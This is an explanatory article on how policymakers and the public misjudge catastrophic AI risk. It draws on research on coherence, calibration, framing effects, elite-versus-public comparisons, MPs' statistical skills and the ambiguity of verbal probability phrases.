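# Reasoning errors about AI risk among policymakers and the public

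## What counts as a reasoning error about an uncertain danger

Reasoning errors about AI risk are mistakes in judging how likely or how large a disaster artificial intelligence might cause, or in revising that judgment when evidence changes. They matter most among policymakers, meaning the ministers, legislators, civil servants, military officers and legislative staff who make public decisions or directly prepare them. They also matter among the public, because legislators answer to voters. Psychologists have studied faulty judgment for decades, but mostly with questions about medicine, money and war, and few studies have asked officials about AI. Much of what we can say about policymakers and AI therefore comes from research in other fields, and we don't know how well it applies.

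Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control, cause mass death, lasting collapse or human extinction. Misuse includes making a biological weapon with a model's help, or using a model to attack the computers behind vital services. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report 2026. That report also has a category of systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. These are serious policy questions, but most of them are not catastrophes in this sense.

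People mean different things by a "catastrophic" AI risk. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a California law, defines a risk from a large AI model as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An official using that definition could put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, and a researcher who means human extinction could put it at 1%, without disagreeing. Anyone judging whether either estimate is mistaken first has to know which outcome it refers to.

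### Three tests of a judgment

A reasoning error is a judgment that contradicts the person's other judgments, does not match outcomes, or changes with irrelevant factors and not with relevant ones. The tests for these errors are coherence, accuracy and responsiveness, respectively. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) describe coherence and accuracy (which they call correspondence) as the gold standards in *How generalizable is good judgment?*. For cases where no right answer is available, they use the "silver standards" of consistency and discrimination, which together make up responsiveness.

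Suppose an official says there is a 70% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on the power grid within five years and, later in the same meeting, a 50% chance of no such attack. The two figures should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about power grids. If the official treated those figures as fair prices, he would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the attack happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. He would spend $1.20 and get back one dollar whether or not the attack happened.

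Coherence also applies to how people combine new evidence with what they already know, such as a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone considers the particular evidence. Mellers and colleagues gave their participants a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. Of women aged 40 who attend screening, 1% have cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. Participants had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Among 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. Only 8 of roughly 103 positive results therefore come from women with cancer, a little under 8%. Someone who answers 80% has ignored the base rate, and this is a coherence error because the right answer follows from the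 given numbers by arithmetic alone. The same arithmetic would apply to a filter that flags dangerous requests to a chatbot. If such requests are rare enough, most of the flagged ones will be harmless, even with a fairly good filter.

A person can pass this test and still have inaccurate beliefs. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but both are wrong.

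Judging the accuracy of probability estimates requires many outcomes. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of probability judgments by national security officials, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and one battle isn't enough to tell which. But a researcher can collect all the battles to which generals gave a 70% chance and count the victories. This tests calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of success. Well-calibrated generals would win about 70% of those battles.

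How many forecasts does this take? Say an adviser calls ten unrelated events 80% likely and six of them happen. That looks poor, but a perfectly calibrated adviser would do that badly or worse about one time in eight. If she calls a hundred such events 80% likely and only sixty happen, luck is no longer a believable excuse. (The officials in Friedman's study had no such excuse either: they were heavily overconfident.)

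A responsive estimate changes when there is good reason to change it and otherwise stays the same. An official reads a memo and puts the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack at 10%. A month later, with no other news in between, she reads the same memo under a new cover sheet and says 30%. Her colleague makes the opposite error when he says 10% both before and after a briefing in which he learns that the safeguards he was counting on failed every trial.

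The first of these failures is easy to find among professionals. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, without knowing that five of the cases appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62% of the repeats, but differed by more than 20 points in 13%. An observer can detect this inconsistency without knowing which patients had heart failure.

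Consistency alone is easy to achieve, though, since a doctor who says 10% every time is consistent. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau therefore proposed a ratio that combines consistency with discrimination, the ability to give different answers to different cases, so that a high score requires both.

In principle, probability theory also determines how far an answer should move. If a warning is three times as likely to appear when a threat is real as when it isn't, someone who put the threat at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to 25% (odds of 3 to 9) after seeing the warning. People rarely agree on how much more likely a piece of evidence about AI would be if the threat were real, so a tester can usually check only whether an answer moved in the right direction.

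### Why accuracy is out of reach for a catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and no one would survive an extinction to record it. When an outcome hasn't been observed, people usually estimate its risk from similar events, as insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to policymakers, argues that there are no events similar enough to human extinction from AI to use this way. It argues that the proposed substitutes (the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution) provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

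Waiting to see whether an AI catastrophe happens does little to settle how likely one is. Suppose one minister believes the chance is 1% a year and another believes it is 0.01% a year. The first would put the probability of ten years without a catastrophe at about 90%, and the second at about 99.9%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

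A forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions can still overstate rare dangers without anyone detecting it. The essay illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never states a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. To have a 95% chance of telling from their scores that she is the worse forecaster, one would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Nobody can therefore grade estimates of AI extinction risk by results, though whether this makes them useless for policy is a separate dispute.

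Research on how people judge such dangers therefore relies on coherence, responsiveness, and accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The first two can still reveal some errors in judgments about the most extreme outcomes. An official who gives a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 but a 1% chance by 2100 has contradicted himself, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2050.

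The evidence is mixed on how well the remaining tests predict accuracy, the missing one. Mellers and colleagues report in their review that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. But they also cite work in which researchers gave more weight to forecasts from people who did well on coherence tasks, which in some cases made the pooled forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. In two surveys of their own, they compared ordinary forecasters and undergraduates with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on short-range questions. One task asked participants to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" in a series of intelligence-style statements, to test whether their reading of a phrase changed with the event. Other tasks were logic and probability puzzles like the mammogram problem. The superforecasters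 tied with or beat the other groups on consistency, discrimination and coherence.

That is encouraging, but superforecasters were the top 2% of tournament participants, well educated and highly motivated, so general ability might explain all of their scores at once. It seems fair to treat good coherence as modest evidence of accuracy. Bad coherence is stronger evidence of inaccuracy, since at least one judgment in an incoherent set must be wrong. Polonioli (2015) argues in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction* that the concepts of coherence and correspondence have both changed in non-trivial ways since their introduction, so two studies of "coherence" may not have measured the same thing.

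A person who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a person who puts it at 20% may both pass every test of their reasoning that anyone can run. They can't both be close to the truth, but the size of an estimate doesn't show that either person reasoned badly.

### One vote, several explanations

A legislator who votes against a bill requiring developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities may have misjudged the risk, as her critics say, but her vote could have other explanations.

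A policymaker may not know a relevant fact. In 2025 several companies added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If she puts the danger at 1% without having heard this, and raises her estimate to 3% when an aide tells her, she lacked a fact, but her reasoning worked as it should. It would be different if she had said she was 95% sure that no company's tests had ever produced such a result. Being wrong once at 95% confidence can be bad luck, but someone who is regularly that certain about things they haven't looked into will turn out to be badly calibrated.

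Or she may agree with the bill's sponsor on every number. Both put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 2%, and both think the bill would lower it to 1.8%. The sponsor thinks the reduction is worth a delay in useful medical software, and she doesn't. No test of probability judgment can settle this, because they disagree about values, namely how much to give up now for a small cut in a large danger, and perhaps how much people not yet born should count.

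She may also reasonably refuse to give a single figure. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to making them. "Somewhere between 0.5% and 15%" can be a sound answer. She makes an error if she says that nobody can know the risk and then argues that it is negligible, because judging it negligible requires the knowledge she has just said nobody can have.

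Finally, she may privately think the danger is 10% and vote no because her party leadership told her to, or because the largest employer in her district builds data centres. Her belief may be sound even though her vote serves another goal. Incentives can also distort the estimates people state. The essay on extinction estimates suggests that a high figure has become a way to signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. It adds that when a scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, unsure forecasters have a reason to report the high end of their range. It doesn't measure the size of either effect. An official who is afraid of sounding alarmist has a reason to understate the figure.

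A legislator's voting record doesn't show which of these cases applies. A researcher has to ask her, preferably in private, how likely she thinks the danger is, separately from which policy she supports. The researcher then has to give her the missing fact and see whether her answer changes, and very few legislators ever complete this process.

### Who takes part in the studies

Vis and Stolwijk (2021), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, assembled 342 surveys of politicians and candidates from eight large projects in 58 countries. Most were surveys of members of the European Parliament or nationally elected politicians. Other studies have reached state legislators and local politicians. Experiments on how politicians process information come mainly from western Europe and the United States. Vis and Stolwijk also asked 23 researchers whom they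 had managed to study, and the answers ranged from local politicians to cabinet ministers. This kind of research rarely includes heads of government, who would make the largest decisions in an AI emergency.

Response rates in the studies reviewed ranged from 10% to 90%. A sample can be representative even when the rate is low. In one experiment with US state legislators, about 30% responded by post and about 10% online, and both groups still resembled the full population. But such checks typically compare observable traits such as party, gender and political experience. They can't show whether legislators who agree to answer probability puzzles reason like those who decline. In online surveys, staff may also have filled in the answers, which makes comparisons between politicians and their advisers less reliable.

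Security officials are easier to reach because many of them attend military colleges. Friedman's study put its questions into the core courses of four such colleges, and more than 90% of most cohorts took part, 1,894 officials in all. That removes most of the volunteer problem, at least for the kind of officer or civil servant whom governments send on these courses. But people still think less hard about a survey than about a war, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition, not of real decisions. He argues that intuition matters because first impressions anchor later judgment, and because officials often have to decide under time pressure with little else to go on. This is plausible, but a real decision about AI would also pass through advisers and committees, who might catch one person's error or might all share it.

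Most experiments with politicians also don't pay for correct answers, so participants lose no money by answering carelessly. These low stakes could inflate the error rate, or hide errors that appear only when a decision affects a career or a party. For these reasons, a sample's average score is an unreliable guide to how well politicians in general reason. Comparisons within a sample are more reliable. If a researcher randomly gives half the legislators one wording and half another, and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference among those who took part. Legislators who never replied might have reacted more or less strongly.

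## Whether officials reason better than the public

Much of the classic research on faulty judgment tested students. It gives a fair idea of the mistakes ministers and legislators will make about AI if they reason as students and other citizens do, but it exaggerates the problem if they reason much better. Several teams have tried to find out by giving politicians and other people the same questions. The questions dealt with loans, diseases, budgets and local nuisances, and none mentioned AI.

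### Two expectations

*In "A League of Their Own?"* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022) describes several reasons to expect politicians to reason better than the public. Politicians have to want office, win over a party and then win over voters, and each step could screen out people who make poor decisions. Once in office, they gain experience that most citizens lack. Mistakes can also end their careers, which gives them a reason to think carefully.

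Expected utility theory, the usual model of rational choice under risk, offers a standard for testing whether officials reason better than the public. Under this theory, a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Their preference between two options also stays the same regardless of how the options are described, a property called invariance. If selection for office and experience in it improve reasoning, politicians should violate invariance less often than other people.

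Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, contrast this view with one in which the personalities of people who seek office, and their work environment, make common errors worse. Some evidence suggests that politicians are unusual people. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, report a survey from late 2011 in which members of the Bundestag were far more willing to take risks than average citizens, and more so than even the self-employed.

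Willingness to take risks isn't an error in itself, but it would be a concern if it came from misjudging the odds. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in the *Online Appendix for “Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior”*, compared how confident 139 politicians were of re-election with how safe they looked based on their last election result. Those who were overconfident by this measure were more likely to choose a gamble in an unrelated problem about a disease. This evidence is only suggestive, because the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced the last result with whether the politician actually won re-election.

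### Four tasks for sitting politicians

Sheffer and colleagues tested the two expectations on incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians did the tasks during interviews, and citizens of the same countries did them in online surveys. The main results below come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, with the number of participants in brackets.

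| Task and measure | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: share choosing the gamble when the options mention lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Framing: share choosing the gamble when the options mention deaths | 80% (154 in both versions together) | 71% (1,557 in both versions together) |
| Sunk cost: share voting to extend a disappointing programme | 84% (382) | 71% (4,415) |
| Status quo: share choosing whichever plan was current policy | 67% (377) | 64% (4,375) |
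| Time: average sum that made waiting two years worthwhile, instead of $10 million soon | $14.3 million (211) | $14.6 million (1,538) |

The first task is a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A country is preparing for an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and you must choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B would have a 33% chance of saving all 600 and a 66% chance of saving nobody.

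Half the participants read a second version. Under programme A, 400 people would die. Under programme B, there would be a 33% chance that nobody would die and a 66% chance that all 600 would.

The two versions describe the same programmes, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die. Yet the second wording raised the share of politicians who chose the gamble from 41% to 80%. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. Each politician saw only one version, assigned at random, so the shift of 39 percentage points means that at least about 39% of them would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Among citizens the shift was 35 points.

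Part of the effect may come from ambiguous wording, since "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400. Someone who reads it as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer programme A, but only in the first version. This explanation is not very reassuring about officials, who would read the same ambiguous sentences in a real briefing. An adviser could describe one AI safety rule as saving a third of the expected victims of an attack, or as leaving two thirds of them to die, and on this evidence the choice of words might decide some votes.

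The researchers also tested whether responsibility matters. Some politicians read that the disease threatened their own country and that they would vote on the programmes as members of its health committee, while others read about an outbreak in Germany. Those with the imaginary vote chose the gamble about as often as the rest. This is weak evidence against the idea that accountability improves judgment, because politicians can't lose their seats over an imaginary vote, and the comparison doesn't show whether the wording affected them less.

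Politicians' results on the sunk-cost task probably look worse than they are. A sunk cost is money already spent that no later choice can recover, and continuing a project because of it is an error. Participants read that the government had put $500 million into small-business loans five years ago and had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The department now wanted another $100 million, which it projected would recover the missing money and pay back the new $100 million as well.

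Politicians were 13 points more likely than citizens to vote yes, which Sheffer and colleagues interpret as a stronger tendency to escalate commitment. But if past losses drove the votes, support should have been higher when the loss was larger. Among politicians, it was 81% with the $200 million loss and 86% with the $50 million loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who believed the department's projection also had a good reason to vote yes, since spending $100 million would bring in at least $150 million. Politicians may have trusted the department more, or liked public spending more. Ideology explains little of the gap, since even politicians who opposed government intervention in the economy voted yes 81% of the time, compared with 71% of citizens.

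In the status-quo task, participants chose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and another with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers described one of the plans, chosen at random, as the existing policy. Among politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was described as the existing policy, and 34% chose it when the 5% plan was. The label changed their choices by 35 percentage points, compared with 28 for citizens. Some preference for existing policy is reasonable because changing course has costs and risks, but participants weren't told of any costs or risks in this task.

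It is doubtful that politicians are more attached to the status quo than citizens. The overall gap is three percentage points, and it comes mostly from Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens chose the existing plan. In Belgium the figures were 64% and 65%. A similar bias in AI policy could favour supporters or opponents of regulation, since the status quo might be an unregulated industry in one country and a licensing law in another.

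The last task measured patience. A town could have a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million or wait two years for a larger sum, and participants said how large that sum had to be for them to wait. On average, politicians and citizens gave almost the same answer. The politicians' average was $14.0 million without a reminder of a coming election and $14.7 million with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even a real difference would only show greater impatience, which is a preference and not a reasoning error.

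The supplement also shows that politicians answered the patience task more consistently than citizens did. The researchers excluded from the averages any inconsistent answers, such as being willing to wait for $12 million but not for $14 million. This removed about 30% of the politicians' sets of answers and about 50% of the citizens'. The politicians may be more coherent, or they may have paid more attention because an interviewer was in the room.

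### Smaller errors of the same kind

Politicians did slightly better in other studies. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) tested whether Dutch members of parliament fit prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility theory. For some of the decisions they used incentives, which most experiments with politicians lack. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, and give too much weight to very small probabilities.

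The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the predicted directions, but somewhat less than other people did. They were swayed just as much by whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses, but they were better at weighting probabilities, which matters for a danger that many people consider very unlikely. Linde and Vis also found that politicians seemed to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. A legislator might treat an AI bill as a loss because she could lose votes over it, even if she thinks it would make the country safer.

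An older experiment had a similar result. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) gave elected politicians a questionnaire and concluded that framing effects do not disappear with expertise. In an earlier version of the paper, they also wrote that the politicians still appeared more rational than students.

In their own experiment, Vis and Stolwijk compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students. In one task, participants read about Vera, a woman who fitted the stereotype of a feminist, and ranked how likely she was to be a bank employee, to be active in the feminist movement, or to be both. "Both" can't be more likely than "bank employee", because every feminist bank employee is a bank employee. Of the 186 politicians who gave a ranking, 134 (72%) put "both" above at least one of its two parts.

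Four of the six possible rankings contain this mistake, so people who ranked at random would make it 67% of the time. The 72% figure shows that most of the politicians gave an incoherent answer, but by itself it doesn't show that the stereotype misled them. Better evidence of that is that 30% chose the one ranking that matches the stereotype (feminist first, both second, bank employee last), compared with the 17% expected from random ranking. Students made the mistake slightly more often, but the difference was only marginally significant. In another task, about the chance of a town making the national headlines, neither group made the equivalent mistake.

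Another task more closely resembles judging large disasters. Some politicians read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their municipality, and others read that 53 were. Both groups considered the problem about equally important and gave it about the same budget. This is scope insensitivity, which means placing nearly the same value on preventing a harm regardless of how many people it would affect. But when the researchers asked them directly, the politicians said the number of people should affect the budget.

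Vis and Stolwijk then compared politicians with each other. Those who had served longer, and those who were party spokespersons on the relevant subject, were no less susceptible to these biases. Long-serving politicians may differ from newcomers in other ways, so this doesn't prove that experience has no effect, but it is some evidence against the idea that years in office train people out of such errors.

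### What 162 comparisons can and cannot show

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer statistically combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Researchers had run each experiment on both an elite sample (current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people) and a sample of the public or of students. The experiments contained 162 paired treatments. A treatment is something researchers give to randomly chosen participants, such as a different wording, and its effect is how much it changes their answers.

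Elites and the public differed significantly in their reactions to 39 of the 162 treatments. But even if the two groups never differed, about eight of 162 tests would come out significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After a correction for these chance results, the differences remained significant for 19 treatments (11.7%). Kertzer also found that elites and the public held much more similar views on foreign policy once he adjusted for demographic characteristics.

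The similar attitudes that Kertzer's paper finds after adjustment suggest that expertise explains little of the gap in opinions, but they don't show whether either group reached its opinions by good reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a blog post on the paper, therefore goes too far when it concludes that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group rather than from expertise.

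Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined the 162 treatments. They removed 23 that didn't belong, such as placebos, and combined treatments from the same study that were nearly identical. Of the 90 that remained, 21 (23%) showed a significant difference after the correction, about double Kertzer's rate. They still judged that his main result held.

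Their larger concern was that most of the treatments hardly affected anyone. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If officials and citizens skim a paragraph meant to change their minds, the two groups will look the same because neither has reacted to it. When a treatment had a significant effect on both groups, elites and the public differed 63% of the time.

That 63% probably overstates the true gap. In a small sample, an effect often reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated it, and an exaggerated effect among officials will then differ from the effect on the public. Guntermann and Lenz themselves warn that there are too few such cases for strong conclusions.

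Small samples can also easily hide a real difference between officials and the public. Suppose a new wording moves the public's answers by 20 points and officials' answers by only 10. A researcher tests 100 officials and 2,000 citizens, and gives half of each group each wording. Chance could easily shift the officials' result by nearly 20 points either way, so the study would detect the difference only about one time in six. Otherwise, the researcher would report "no significant difference", even though officials were half as susceptible as the public. To detect the difference four times in five, the researcher would need about 1,300 officials, which is twice the membership of Britain's House of Commons.

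So "not significantly different" is a much weaker claim than "the same". But the politicians' results alone can show whether they are susceptible to framing at all. Sheffer and colleagues found a 39-point shift among 154 politicians, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. That rules out the possibility that framing has no effect on politicians, though they could be somewhat more or less susceptible than citizens.

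In the replication, Guntermann and Lenz also repeated their count without the treatments that tested well-established psychological biases, and the share of significant differences between elites and the public rose from 23% to 30%. Subtracting one count from the other leaves 24 treatments that did test such biases, and only about one of them showed a significant difference. These comparisons also suffer from small samples, but they suggest that officials and citizens are most alike in these familiar biases.

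The gaps that did appear often concerned politics itself. In one study that Guntermann and Lenz describe, citizens thought voters would punish candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought that, if anything, such support might help them. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have focused on such questions. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) used seven pairs of surveys, with 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was.

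Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. In some of them, he changed only which party would benefit. When he asked about democratic principles in the abstract, politicians were more committed than the public to protecting political minorities, but in the concrete cases all groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This may reveal their values more than any mistake in reasoning. Still, it is a reason not to judge officials by their answers to general questions, including how carefully they would handle a dangerous technology.

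### Carrying the findings over to AI

When the public shows a well-known bias in an experiment, officials will probably show it too, but the size of the effect is harder to predict than its direction. If a new wording moves citizens' estimates of AI risk by 15 points, it might move officials' estimates by 8 or by 20, and researchers would have to test officials to find out. Results from the public are a weaker guide on questions where officials have special motives or knowledge, such as how voters will react to an AI law.

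Officials may still know more than the public. A defence official may have read classified reports on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and her estimate deserves more weight if it uses them. Her position alone doesn't justify that weight, since the security officials in Friedman's study were overconfident even within their own field. Her years in office also can't have taught her much about forecasting an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

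Suppose a general tells a parliamentary committee that the chance of losing control of an advanced AI system is 1%, and a junior analyst says it is 10%. Rank gives the committee no reason to favour the general's estimate. It would do better to ask each of them what evidence would change their estimate and how accurate their past forecasts were.

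## Reading and stating probabilities

Members of a committee can't weigh a general's 1% against an analyst's 10% unless they understand what the two figures mean, and many legislators struggle with easier problems. In late 2011 the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 97 British MPs for the probability of getting two heads if you spin a coin twice. The answer is 25%, because the first spin gives heads half the time and the second gives heads in half of those cases. 40% of the MPs got it right. When the Royal Statistical Society commissioned a second survey ten years later, 52% of 101 MPs did.

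### Coins and virus tests

The most common wrong answer was 50%, which 45% of MPs gave in the first survey and 32% in the second, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*. That is the chance of getting heads on a single toss. MPs have probably improved since 2011, but the samples are too small to be sure. In *Behind the numbers*, the statistician Anthony Masters estimates that the change in the share answering correctly was between a fall of 1 percentage point and a rise of 24. MPs also answered the first survey face to face and the second online, where they could more easily work out the answer on paper or ask somebody.

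The public did worse on the coin question. Masters reports in a second *Behind the numbers* article that 25% of 2,001 UK adults got it right in December 2021, while 40% gave the answer as 50%.

Legislators need the same multiplication when a developer describes several layers of safeguards. If two safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both will fail against only 1%. But if the same trick gets past both, they could both fail against the full 10%. A legislator who can't do the first calculation is unlikely to ask whether the failures are related.

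MPs lost their advantage over the public on a question about a test for a virus. The test wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 people who don't have the virus, and respondents had to choose the probability that someone who tests positive has it. The options were 99.9%, 99%, 1%, 0.01%, "not enough information to know" and "don't know". The correct answer is "not enough information to know", which 16% of MPs and 15% of the public chose.

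Suppose that the test never misses an infected person and that a million people take it. If one person in 10,000 has the virus, 100 of them are infected and all 100 test positive. The other 999,900 people produce about 1,000 false positives, so only 100 of the 1,100 positive results, or about 9%, are correct. Now suppose that one person in ten has the virus. All 100,000 infected people test positive, along with 900 of the 900,000 who aren't infected, so about 99% of the positive results are correct. The results differ only because the base rate changed. A real test also misses some infections, so you would need to know how many to do the same calculation.

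The 16% figure probably makes MPs look somewhat worse than they are. Many people were taking COVID-19 tests that winter, and an MP who assumed that infection was common could reasonably have answered 99%. An answer of 99.9% is harder to defend, because an MP who gave it had probably confused the chance that a healthy person tests negative, which is 99.9%, with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill.

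A minister could make a similar mistake when a company announces that its new model has passed safety tests. Suppose the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. If half of all models at this level were dangerous, one in six of those that passed would still be dangerous. If only one in 100 were dangerous, the figure would be about one in 500. Nobody knows this base rate for advanced AI. The pass should make the minister less worried, but he can't work out the probability of danger from the tests' success rate alone.

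### What people mean by "likely"

Advisers often avoid these calculations by stating probabilities in words. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the estimate. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

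Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant by it. One had meant a 20% chance of an attack, another had meant 80%, and the rest were somewhere in between.

A vague phrase can also hide a change of mind. A follow-up estimate, *NIE 29 1* (1951), reported that the Soviet Union's satellite states had become more capable of attacking with little or no warning. It said that developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion, then repeated the words "serious possibility". A reader couldn't tell whether the estimated odds had risen by 5 points, by 20 points or not at all.

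Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for things they couldn't put odds on, and never to modify it with a word like "serious". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that the scale gave language a false precision. He conceded to them that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word.

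Kent also noticed a problem with his own scale. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but a reader who sees the word "improbable" will probably dismiss it. The problem is worse for catastrophic AI risk. On Kent's scale, an adviser who thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills millions should write that it will "almost certainly not" happen. This wording would be correct, but it would probably reassure a minister whom the number would have alarmed.

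A misunderstanding of this kind preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean the odds were favourable. The man who wrote their report later claimed he had expected others to read "fair" as "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe the episode in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2018).

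Surveys suggest that people interpret some probability words more consistently than others. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that nearly all the intelligence organisations it reviewed adopted official scales of words after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war.

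These scales help only if readers see them at the right moment. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants stated the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers had in mind. The researchers then divided the overlap between each participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, when it officially means 5% to 20%, would have an overlap of 10 points out of 19 and score 53%.

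Participants who saw only the words scored 32% on average, compared with 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets straight after the phrase. Even with the numbers in brackets, many people kept their own interpretation of the phrase. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase, made much less difference. Some of Kent's supporters had wanted to print his scale inside the back cover of every intelligence estimate, but these results suggest that few readers would have benefited.

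In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets and found that they also didn't fully follow the official scales for probability words. The scales themselves differ. NATO uses "likely" for 60% to 90%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 66% to 100%, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

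The meaning of a probability word also seems to depend on how bad the outcome is. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The researchers suggest that some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. An AI researcher might call a catastrophe "quite likely" at 10%, because 10% is shockingly high for such an outcome, and a legislator might take that to mean 70%.

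Suppose an AI developer writes in a safety report that there is a "very low" risk of its new model helping someone cause mass deaths, and gives no number. A reader who knows the American intelligence scale might equate this with "very unlikely" and assume 5% to 20%. Another, who used to work in aircraft safety, might assume less than one in a million. Their estimates would differ by a factor of at least 50,000. "Low" is even vaguer than "unlikely", since a developer can use it for a combination of probability and harm, or to compare a model with its competitors. Readers also can't tell whether the rating covers one model for six months or all the company's models for ten years.

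The European Food Safety Authority reviewed studies of climate reports in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* and concluded that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones when these are expressed in words. Dhami and colleagues cite evidence that analysts give much higher figures than intended for phrases meant to convey less than 10%. But they also mention an early study in which people who received intelligence reports gave the phrases lower figures than the analysts who wrote the reports. None of these studies used AI safety reports, so we can't say which way a legislator would misread "very low".

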